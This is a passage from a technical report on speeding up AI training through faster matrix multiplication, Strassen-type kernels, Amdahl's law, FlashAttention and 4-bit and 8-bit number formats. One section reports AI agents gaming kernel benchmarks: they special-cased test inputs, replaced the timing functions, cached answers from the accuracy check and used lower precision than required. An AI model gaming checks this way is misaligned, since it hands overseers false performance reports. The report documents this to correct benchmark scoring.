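The last row applies mainly to finished models, whose parameters no longer change. During training, the chip has to recompute these sums after every update, although it can reuse them for all the text it processes between updates. For the Llama 3 product above, fusing the final additions cuts the extra time on an H100 from 0.74 to 0.43 milliseconds, which is still almost twice the time saved.

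Older experiments also show how much fusing can help. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) lowered the break-even size from at least 7,168 to 1,536. But the comparison was with cuBLAS's routine for 32-bit numbers. Chips process these much more slowly, so avoiding a multiplication saves more time.

On-chip memory is too small to fuse every step, so FalconGEMM still writes the seven sums of A-blocks and the seven sums of B-blocks to main memory. For n = 16,384, these sums take up 1.9 GB of extra space, more than the two input matrices and the result together (1.6 GB). In *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs*, Huang, Yu and van de Geijn name the need for such extra space as a reason conventional versions of Strassen's algorithm have seen limited use.

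Dividing the work evenly is also harder. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a product of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices breaks into 256 groups of seven tiles, which are shared among the H20's 78 processors. Each processor handles one group at a time, so most are idle in the fourth and last round, and the run takes 22% longer than it would if the work were divided evenly. Splitting groups between processors solved this problem but scattered the memory accesses. The chip then reached its power limit and slowed from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz, until the team also reordered the work. With all these changes, one level of Strassen's method was on average 7.8% faster than cuBLAS on square matrices of 16-bit numbers, compared with 5.3% for the simple version. Performing seven products instead of eight could make it at most 14.3% faster.

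### Rounding errors and small number formats

Strassen's formulas add terms that later cancel, and rounding can keep them from cancelling exactly. Suppose A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 1,000. The schoolbook method gives C₁₂ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 1,000 = 1. Strassen's method calculates M₃ = 1 × (1 − 1,000) = −999 and M₅ = (1 + 0) × 1,000 = 1,000, then adds them. If the chip keeps two significant digits, −999 becomes −1,000 and the sum is 0 instead of 1.

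In the schoolbook method, the error in each entry of the product depends only on the numbers that contribute to that entry, but in Strassen's method it can depend on the largest numbers anywhere in the two matrices. This weaker guarantee matters most in small number formats such as 8-bit floating point (FP8), whose usual version keeps little more than one significant decimal digit.

*Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates the typical rounding error in this format. In its model, one level of Strassen's method has twice the error of the schoolbook method. Other versions with different coefficients also need only seven multiplications, but the paper proves that none can have a modelled error below 5/3 times the schoolbook method's. The factors multiply with each level, so two levels of the best version give about 2.8 times the schoolbook error. In tests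 on complete language models, switching from Strassen's original formulas to the best version removed 55% of the extra prediction error in Qwen2.5-72B but only 10% in Llama-3.3-70B.

Rounding also causes a problem specific to language models. Each row of A represents a token, and in the schoolbook method a token's output row depends only on its own input row. Strassen's method adds the rows of different tokens together and relies on the unwanted parts cancelling. If rounding keeps them from cancelling completely, a later token can influence the output for an earlier one.

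Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with the language model Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice science questions. Two levels of Strassen's method in FP8 lowered the model's accuracy from 34.6% to 18.8%. Two improved versions restored accuracy to about the original level. But replacing only the later text, which should not have affected the scores, changed 5.8% of the answers with one version and 10% with the other. With an ordinary FP8 kernel, the same replacement changed none.

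Such a leak could be a serious problem in training, where a model predicts every token of a text in a single pass, because it could give the model traces of the tokens it is supposed to predict. The experiments covered only finished models, so the size of the effect in training is unknown.

Integers avoid rounding errors because a chip can add and subtract them exactly. With 8-bit integers, Xie and colleagues got exactly the same results as the schoolbook method. But the sums can overflow. An 8-bit integer can hold values up to 127, and one level of Strassen's method adds two entries before multiplying, so the entries must not exceed 63. With two levels, the limit is 31. By the same rule, 4-bit integers, which hold values up to 7, would limit entries to 3 for one level and 1 for two.

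The team also found a way to correct overflows and use the full 8-bit range with two levels. If the kernel corrects only the affected entries, it needs 86 to 89% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method, compared with 77% without correction. If it corrects whole rows and columns, which suits matrix units better, it needs more than twice as many as the schoolbook method.

### Measured speeds

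The best-known speed tests of such methods come from DeepMind's AlphaTensor. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used this system to search for methods that run quickly on a particular chip. They rewarded it for short running times on 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. The resulting methods need 49 block products, as many as two levels of Strassen's method. The schoolbook method needs 64, so the new methods could be at most 31% faster.

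On Nvidia's V100, the method AlphaTensor found for that chip was 8.5% faster than cuBLAS for matrices of size 8,192 and 23.9% faster at 20,480. Two levels of Strassen's method gained 4.3% and 21.3%. On Google's TPU v2, AlphaTensor's gains were 10.3% and 13.9%. Google DeepMind summarised the results as "10-20% faster", but the V100 gain was below that range at the smaller size and above it at the larger.

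Fawzi and colleagues report that the search sometimes selected methods with more additions than Strassen's because the compiler could fuse them more easily. The gains also depended heavily on the chip. When the team ran the method optimized for one chip on the other chip, the speed-up at size 8,192 fell below 5%.

More recent tests use newer chips and smaller number formats. The table gives the change in speed relative to a schoolbook kernel on the same chip.

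| Test | Chip and format | Matrices | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H20, 16-bit | 960 shapes from three AI models | +7.5% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | A100, 32-bit | the same | +11.8% on average |
| Xie and colleagues, one level | H20, 8-bit integers | eight layer shapes, 8,192 tokens | +9 to +12% |
| Xie and colleagues, one level | H200, FP8 | several shapes | −9.9 to −15.4% |
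| Xie and colleagues, one level | H100, FP8 | several shapes | −11.3 to −21.2% |

Zhu and colleagues' averages include matrix multiplications for which their system fell back on the schoolbook method. Where it used a faster method, the gains were 11.1% on the H20 and 17.0% on the A100.

These results fit the roofline estimate well. Strassen-type methods are faster on the H20, which has little arithmetic power for its memory bandwidth, and slower on the H100. The loss is smaller on the H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but faster memory. Xie and colleagues also attribute the losses to the steps before and after the multiplications.

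Better kernels may help Strassen-type algorithms save more time. In June 2026, Jangda presented SubCuber, a compiler that generates kernels for these algorithms on Nvidia chips. Its kernels are up to 12% faster than cuBLAS and CUTLASS with one level of recursion and up to 22% faster with two, compared with 8% and 16% for earlier approaches. For matrix products from language models, including the largest Llama 3, the gain is up to 16%. These are best cases, and all the language-model products come from inference, the use of a finished model.

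Gains in complete systems have been less consistent. FalconGEMM sped up prompt processing by 12.2% on an H20 with 16-bit numbers, when the sums of parameters were computed in advance. Xie and colleagues' integer kernels raised the throughput of SGLang, a program for running language models, by 1.2 to 5.6% over its FP8 version.

None of these measurements comes from training a language model. The closest example is StraGCN, a 2025 system that Zhu and colleagues list among earlier work. It uses Strassen's method to train graph networks, which learn from data about connections, such as links between web pages. Training these networks involves multiplying matrices of mostly zeros by ordinary ones, so StraGCN's results are weak evidence about language models.

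### Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose

Some calculations multiply a matrix X by its transpose Xᵀ, which is X with its rows and columns swapped. The result is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only about half of it. *Efficiently Parallelizable Strassen-Based Multiplication of a Matrix by its Transpose* (2021) combines this shortcut with Strassen's method. It splits the result into four blocks and treats the two diagonal blocks as smaller problems of the same kind. It uses Strassen's method to compute the block below the diagonal, then transposes that block to get the fourth.

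RXTX, which Dmitry Rybin and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes XXᵀ with about 5% fewer operations than earlier Strassen-based methods. It could have only a small effect on training, because the forward and backward passes multiply text data, parameters and error signals by one another, and these products do not generally have the form XXᵀ. Muon, a method for turning the calculated corrections into parameter updates, does compute XXᵀ, but that step is a minor part of a training run. RXTX also has to form sums of blocks, so the limits on memory traffic apply to it as well.

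### Chips designed for Strassen's method

Optimists can reply that today's chips are designed for the schoolbook method. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) proposes chips that carry out Strassen's method directly. It reports that earlier versions on ordinary processors became faster than the schoolbook method only once matrices reached a size of between 896 and 20,000, depending on the study. The proposed designs come closer to the theoretical saving. Like Google's TPUs, they use systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour. Adders next to the grid can form the block sums as the data flows in, without sending them to main memory first.

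Such a chip would also need larger multipliers or more rounding. The exact sum of two 8-bit integers can take 9 bits, and a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of its width, so 9-bit multipliers would take up about 27% more area than 8-bit ones. One level of Strassen's method, however, increases the number of products per second by at most 14.3%. The extra area is about 13% for 16-bit integers, which roughly cancels the gain, and 56% for 4-bit integers, so the trend towards smaller formats makes the method less attractive. Floating-point designs could round the sums instead, but that would introduce the errors described above.

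Chip designers could instead increase memory bandwidth. A chip with the H100's peak rate would need about 13 × 10^12 bytes per second, almost four times the H100's bandwidth, for separate additions to break even at n = 8,192. Nvidia has raised bandwidth and arithmetic speed together, so the B300 has nearly the same ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth as the H100. A designer who changed the ratio would also need software that chooses a method for each matrix shape, as FalconGEMM does, and evidence that models still train well with the additional rounding.

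## What a faster kernel does for a whole training run

A faster kernel shortens only the part of a training run spent running that kernel. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the same point in 1967 about computers with several processors. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which only one part gets faster.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a run takes T hours and one kernel accounts for a share f of that time. The kernel then takes fT hours and everything else takes (1 − f)T. A new version that is s times as fast needs only fT/s hours, so the whole run takes (1 − f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

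speed-up of the run = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a kernel takes up a fraction f of a training run's time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the run's time saved is f × (1 − 1/s). For example, if a kernel takes 20% of the run and becomes twice as fast, the run gets 10% shorter. However fast the kernel becomes, the whole run can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 in this example.

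When several kernels improve, their savings add up. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) write the law as this sum and point out that tests of new kernels measure s but not f. Leaving out f can be misleading, because making a kernel ten times as fast saves 0.9% of the run's time if the kernel took 1% of it, while making a kernel 10% faster saves 4.5% if it took half.

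### AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini

Google has published both numbers for one of its own kernels. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, 23% faster. Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Turning the formula round gives the kernel's share of the run:

f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5%.

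Google rounds the saving to a whole per cent, so the kernel's share of training time could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Even if the kernel had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

Five percent is a small share for a matrix multiplication kernel, because matrix products make up most of the computation. Presumably other kernels handle most of Gemini's matrix products. The 23% is an average over many matrix shapes. If the shapes that take up the most training time improved by less, the kernel's share was larger than 5%.

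The gain came from better tiling. Larger tiles let the chip reuse each number more often, but they may not fit in on-chip memory and can leave part of the chip idle. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, so the kernel contains a rule that chooses one. AlphaEvolve rewrote this rule, timed each version on real chips, and kept the faster ones. The kernel still performs every multiplication of the schoolbook method but groups them differently, so the gain did not come from AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, which Google announced on the same day. In the utilisation formula, the number of operations stays the same, but the chips execute them at a higher rate.

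AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which, according to the announcement, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This probably saves Google more computing time than the Gemini result, because the percentage, though smaller, applies to all of Google's data centres.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google now uses the system regularly in designing its AI chips, and AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage. One customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken at least half of the original time. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's.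 The model's quality also improved, which suggests that AlphaEvolve changed more than the kernels.

### Where the time goes in a large run

Few developers publish a full breakdown of a large training run. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, contains one of the most detailed. DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter model on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 920 hours. The last column applies Amdahl's law to each activity separately.

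| Activity | Share of time | Speed-up of the run if it took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products with parameters | 51% | 2.04 |
| Repeating earlier calculations to save memory | 17% | 1.20 |
| Waiting for chips that handle other layers | 9% | 1.10 |
| Attention | 8% | 1.09 |
| Exchanging data between chips that share a layer | 7% | 1.08 |
| Updating the parameters | 3% | 1.03 |
| Other | 5% | 1.05 |

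The repeated calculations are also mostly matrix products. Adding them to the first row gives 68%, and including some of the work in attention brings the total to about 70%. If all of these products took no time, the run would be 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as fast.

The next table applies the same 70% to the 11.1-day example run, assuming every matrix product speeds up by the factor in the second column.

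| Change to the matrix products | s | Speed-up of the run | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of Strassen's method, with no overhead | 1.14 | 1.10 | 10.1 days |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 1.54 | 7.2 days |
| Exponent 2.807, constant factor 1 | 6.5 | 2.45 | 4.5 days |
| Exponent 2.25, constant factor 1 | 1,448 | 3.33 | 3.3 days |

The last two rows assume, unrealistically, that reducing the number of multiplications for 16,384-by-16,384 matrices reduces the time by the same factor. Even then, going from 6.5 to 1,448 times fewer multiplications would save only about 1.2 more days, because by then almost all the remaining time goes to other work.

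The share of training time spent on each operation also changes with the size of the model. In a much smaller Gopher model, with 417 million parameters, attention took 39% of the time, so a faster attention kernel could speed up training by at most 1.64 times. In the largest model, the limit was 1.09 times. A developer who tests a kernel on a small model can therefore badly overestimate how much it would speed up training of a large one.

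The Gopher run is six years old, and chips and software have changed a lot since. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight AMD MI300X chips. Matrix products took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes, so faster matrix multiplication could make these passes at most about 2.5 times faster. The largest reason the chips fell short of their theoretical speed was that they ran below their maximum clock frequency, which chips do to manage power. This slowed the chips more than idle matrix units, communication or the gaps between kernels did. But a run on eight chips within one machine avoids most of the communication that a large run needs.

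On larger systems, communication between chips can take as much time as arithmetic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from a company's training jobs on 384 to 1,664 chips. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of the time for the five models. If communication takes 55% of a run and matrix products take 70% of the rest, the products account for about 32% of the run. Even if they took no time, the run would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

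Mixture-of-experts models need especially heavy communication because the chips have to send each token to the experts that will process it. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MegaScale-MoE* that communication took 32% of the training time of one such model at ByteDance. They redesigned the training software to send less data and to do more of the sending while the chips compute. A model with 352 billion parameters then trained up to 1.88 times as fast on 1,440 Nvidia chips as it did with Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The largest speedup cut training time by 47%, far more than a Strassen-type kernel could. Megatron-LM is general-purpose software, though, so ByteDance's gain over its own earlier system may have been smaller.

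Jin and colleagues also expect communication between chips to become more important, because the chips' arithmetic has improved faster than the links between them. Faster arithmetic reduces the share of the run spent on matrix products, so each further speedup of them saves less time. If matrix products take 70% of the time and become twice as fast, their share drops to 54%.

Sending data while the chips compute also changes the calculation, because Amdahl's law applies to jobs whose parts run one after another. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, including 70 hours of matrix products, and 20 hours of communication happen during those 70. If the products took no time, the communication would still take 20 hours. The run would then take 50 hours instead of the 30 given by Amdahl's law, and the speed-up would be 2 instead of 3.3.

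Failures add time that a profile of normal operation leaves out. In the Beam run, counting the warm-up after restarts lowered utilisation from 21% to 18%, so roughly a seventh of the time went to warming up. If a run loses that much time, matrix products that take 70% of normal operation take only 60% of the whole run, and the limit on the overall speedup from faster matrix products falls from 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

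### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems could still shorten training noticeably if they improved many kernels at once. Ten kernels like the one for Gemini, each taking 5% of the run's time and each made 23% faster, would together shorten the run by about 9%. Writing kernels by hand is slow, and Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced weeks of expert work on the Gemini kernel to days of automated experiments. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta, which made kernels for production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours. In one successful case, it fused a matrix product with the step that rescales the result.

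Most other results come from KernelBench, the standard test, which has 250 problems. A model receives a calculation written in PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, and must write a faster kernel for it. Agarwal and colleagues used 56 of the simplest problems, each with a single operation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of them. In 22 cases its kernel was faster than the best existing version, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. The best open-weights model they tested solved 30% and beat the existing version in three cases.

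*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual scoring had made AI-written kernels look much better than they were. GPT-5.5's correct kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules but only 0.88 times after two corrections. With those corrections, none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average.

The more important correction was to the baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit numbers in the chip's general-purpose units. One line of code makes it use the matrix units instead, which can make large matrix products up to eight times faster, with slightly more rounding. Engineers routinely use this setting, but it was off in the benchmark, so just turning it on could be enough to give a kernel a large measured speed-up.

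The other correction was to test the kernels on more varied inputs. One KernelBench problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original test used only positive numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as in the test, and this kernel passed with a reported 374-fold speed-up.

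Agarwal and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own results. The benchmark accepts small errors in the output, but on four of the first 60 problems the correct values are so small that an output of all zeros passes. One kernel wrote 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283. They noticed it only because no real kernel could be that fast. Another faulty kernel, with a less conspicuous speed-up of 1.741, remained their best result for two days.

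Such cases are common when AI agents search for fast kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploiting the test. In 259 of them, the agent used less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 replaced the functions that measure running time, so the benchmark recorded times that were too short. In 67 cases, the kernel stored the correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the speed test without calculating anything.

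AI-written kernels can still be useful despite the low averages, because an engineer can keep the fast ones and discard the rest. Even after the corrections, GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch's on 52% of single operations and 32% of complete networks. But they needed more memory than PyTorch's in 28% of cases. This can slow training, because chips that run short of memory may have to repeat calculations, as in the Gopher run.

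To estimate the effect on real workloads, Agarwal and colleagues profiled the training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Matrix products and attention took 64.4% of the time and already ran on highly tuned kernels. Updating the parameters took 18.2%. This step mostly moves data. Reading and writing the roughly 88 GB involved should take about 59 milliseconds at a realistic memory speed, and the step took 56 milliseconds, so a better kernel would save almost no time there. Only 16.1% of the time went to operations that the team considered open to improvement.

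If GPT-5.6 improved these operations as often and by as much as it did on KernelBench, training time would fall by just over 1%. The paper's table gives 2.4% for this case, but that figure appears to use the higher success rate and speed-up measured on recommendation systems. AI-written kernels help more in those systems, where up to 58% of the running time was open to improvement, much of it in one kernel that looks up table entries.

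The estimate of about 1% has two weaknesses. First, the chips update the parameters once per batch, however much text the batch contains, so this step takes a smaller share of a large run. It took 3% for Gopher, with 6 million tokens per batch. Second, and more seriously, the estimate assumes that the kernels for matrix products cannot improve. AlphaEvolve beat the expert-written tiling rule by 23%, and Jangda's Strassen-type kernels can beat Nvidia's libraries. Making the tuned kernels in the Qwen run 10% faster would shorten it by 5.9%, about five times the saving from all the smaller operations. AI systems have much less room to improve these kernels than untuned code, but most of the potential saving is in these kernels.

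### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far AI systems contribute to AI development, reports a much larger speed-up. Anthropic gives every new version of its Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude can rewrite, run and time the code any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

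Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. If a program becomes 52 times as fast while doing the same arithmetic in the same number format, the starting code can't have used more than 1/52, or 1.9%, of the chip's peak rate, because the new version can't use more than 100%.

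Production runs start from much higher utilisation. Meta's largest Llama 3 run achieved 41%, so perfect software could have made it at most 2.4 times as fast on the same chips. Because matrix products alone reach only about 80% of the H100's peak, the practical limit is closer to 2. A larger speedup would require a number format with a higher peak rate, or a change to the model or its training method.

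Untuned code can gain so much because the speed-ups from ordinary fixes multiply. A slow program may use the wrong arithmetic units, process too few tokens at a time, or leave the chip idle between thousands of tiny kernels. If three fixes each make it about 3.7 times as fast, together they make it about 52 times as fast. Engineers at AI companies have already made such fixes in their production code. Suppose a training job takes 52 hours with simple code and 2 hours with the engineers' tuned code. If an AI system cuts that to 1 hour, the job runs 52 times as fast as it did with the simple code, but the company's training runs become only twice as fast.

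The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people, since they all start from the same code. In under a year, Claude's speed-up rose from slightly below what a skilled researcher achieves in four to eight hours to 13 times the researcher's.

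## Savings from memory traffic and number formats

Engineers have shortened real training runs considerably by moving less data to and from memory and by storing numbers in fewer bits. Neither change lowers the nominal FLOP of a run. FlashAttention, the best-known example of reducing memory traffic, performs more operations than the method it replaced.

### FlashAttention step by step

In attention, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. If the matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for all N tokens of a text, the calculation is

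S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

S contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. Each row of the output O is an average of the values using these weights. Each layer runs many such calculations, called heads, side by side.

A simple attention program writes the score table S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result P, and reads P again to multiply it by V. For 8,192 tokens, S has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB in a 16-bit format. With 128 numbers per query, Q takes up only 2 MB. Almost all the memory traffic therefore comes from S and P, which the program uses only briefly.

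*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids writing these tables to main memory by using tiling, as matrix multiplication kernels do. Its kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes the matching piece of S on the chip, uses it and discards it.

Softmax makes this difficult because it needs the total of a whole row, while the chip has only part of the row at any time. FlashAttention solves the problem with a running softmax. For each row it stores the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials so far. It subtracts m from every score first, which prevents overflow and leaves the final weights unchanged. When a block contains a larger score, the kernel corrects the old sum:

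new sum = exp(old m − new m) × old sum + the block's sum of exp(score − new m).

Suppose the first block of a row has the scores 2 and 1, and the second has 4 and 0. After the first block, m is 2 and the sum is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second block increases m from 2 to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1 + e⁻⁴, which gives 1.203. Computing the whole row at once gives the same number. The kernel corrects the partly finished output in the same way, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

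The backward pass needs the attention weights, P, again. Ordinary code keeps P in memory from the forward pass, but FlashAttention keeps only m and the sum for each row and recomputes each piece of P on the chip. The extra arithmetic takes less time than reading P from main memory would.

Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on an A100 by running the attention of GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI language model, on texts of 1,024 tokens. The figures cover the forward and backward passes.

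| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (10^9 FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention but was 5.7 times as fast, because it moved only about a ninth as much data. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB, which takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 × 10^12 bytes per second. That is about half of standard attention's running time or more. Strassen's method, by contrast, performs fewer operations on these chips but moves more data.

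Researchers had already tried to speed up attention with approximate methods, which reduce arithmetic by skipping or compressing some of the comparisons between tokens. Many of these methods saved no time in practice. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FlashAttention was faster than every approximate method on sequences of up to 512 tokens. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, some approximate methods were faster because they saved enough arithmetic to outweigh their overhead.

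The speedup for a whole training run depended on the code it replaced. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, trained 15% faster than the speed record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common public code. By Amdahl's law, a 5.7-fold gain in attention alone can triple the speed of a run only if attention took about 80% of the original time. The public code was therefore either very slow at attention or slower in other parts too.

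### Attention on current chips

Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can use substantially less memory traffic than FlashAttention at every size of on-chip memory. Later versions are instead designed to keep the matrix units busy while the chip does other work. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 1,613 × 10^12 FLOP per second on Nvidia's B200, or 71% of its 16-bit peak. The FlashAttention-4 kernel is up to 1.3 times as fast as the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's own library.

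On the B200, exponentials are a bigger obstacle to fast attention than main memory. Nvidia doubled the speed of the matrix units from the H100 to the B200 but left the units that compute exponentials unchanged. For a typical tile, the H100 needs 4,096 clock cycles for the matrix products and 2,048 for the exponentials. The B200 needs 2,048 for each, so any exponentials that do not overlap with the products slow the kernel down. Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to the general-purpose units, which approximate them with polynomials, and skipped unnecessary corrections to the running softmax. Nvidia has since doubled the exponential rate in the B300 and reports that this made attention up to 1.3 times as fast in MLPerf.

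Little is left to gain in this kernel. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed number where possible, which removes the corrections. This version is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. For the attention used in language models, where each token attends only to earlier ones, the backward pass became 8.0% faster but the forward pass 1.5% slower. In one profiled kernel without this restriction, the matrix units were already active in 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, so removing every idle cycle would make it only 3.7% faster at the same clock speed.

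### What the number formats store

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range, and the fraction bits set the precision. The table shows the formats most relevant to training, with peak rates from Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. GB200 and GB300 are systems built from B200 and B300 chips.

| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error | Peak rate, GB200 | Peak rate, GB300 |
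|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 6% | 2 | 2 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 and 1 | 6 | 20% | 4 | 6 |

The rounding errors apply to numbers well inside each format's range. Smaller numbers lose more precision, and the smallest are rounded to zero. The 4-bit format can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

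Halving the bits per number halves the data a chip has to move for the same matrix. The wires that feed the matrix units can deliver twice as many numbers per cycle, and narrower multipliers take up less area, so designers can fit enough of them to process the extra numbers. The chip's peak arithmetic rate therefore usually doubles. It can rise further if designers devote more of the chip to one format, as Nvidia did with 4-bit arithmetic in the GB300.

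### How training tolerates so few digits

Many numbers in training are far too small for these formats. A correction of 0.003 would become zero in the 4-bit format, whose smallest positive value is 0.5. Training software therefore stores numbers in blocks that share a scaling factor. For example, a block might contain 0.012, 0.0034, −0.0011 and 0.0004. Dividing by a factor of 0.002 gives 6, 1.7, −0.55 and 0.2, which round to 6, 1.5, −0.5 and 0. Multiplying these by 0.002 gives 0.012, 0.003, −0.001 and 0, so only the smallest number is lost.

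Smaller blocks help because one unusually large number then affects fewer neighbours. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scaling factor and uses one more factor for the whole matrix. The block factors raise storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per number.

A second problem arises when the chip adds up thousands of products. If a running total has three significant digits and has reached 1,000, adding 0.4 leaves it at 1,000, even if this is done a thousand times. The total therefore needs more digits than the numbers being added. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of 8-bit training, reports that Nvidia's 8-bit matrix units keep these totals to 14 bits of precision.

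DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, dealt with both problems in its 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the kernels move each running total to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 elements and continue it there in 32 bits. Each scaling factor covers either 128 numbers in a row or a 128-by-128 block, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The most sensitive steps, including attention and the choice of experts, stay in 16 or 32 bits.

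### Results of 8-bit and 4-bit training

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first tested the method on two smaller models, which had 16 billion and 230 billion parameters according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss, according to the review *DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of the full model for comparison.

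In its first long 4-bit experiment, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in 4 bits and once mostly in 8. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit run's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models had similar scores on most tests, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise.

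Nvidia took several additional measures to keep the run stable. It left 16% of the parameter-matrix layers in 16 bits, because training diverged when all of them used 4 bits. It also rounded the error signals up or down at random. A value of 2.2, for example, has an 80% chance of becoming 2 and a 20% chance of becoming 3, so the rounding errors average out. Removing any one of the measures made the loss worse.

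These exceptions reduce the gain in speed. If 84% of the work in these layers runs at four times the 16-bit rate and the rest at the 16-bit rate, the layers run 2.7 times as fast on a GB200 as they would entirely in 16 bits. The 8-bit twin, with about 5% of its layers in 16 bits, would be 1.9 times as fast. In these layers, 4-bit training would then be about 1.4 times as fast as 8-bit training on a GB200 and 1.75 times as fast on a GB300, compared with 2 and 3 times at peak rates. These are estimates, because the experiment tested accuracy and not speed.

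A developer can usually bring a higher loss back down by training on more text, which takes more computation. Nvidia measured how much more text a model needs with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format with blocks of 32 numbers and coarser scaling factors, to match NVFP4. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 2.5% above the 16-bit loss with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. If every percentage point requires 36% more tokens, closing the 1.5% gap between NVFP4 and 16 bits would take about 60% more, which would cancel the estimated gain over 8 bits on a GB200. This calculation is rough, and similar test scores suggest that the gap matters less in practice. Nvidia also found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training reduces the gap.

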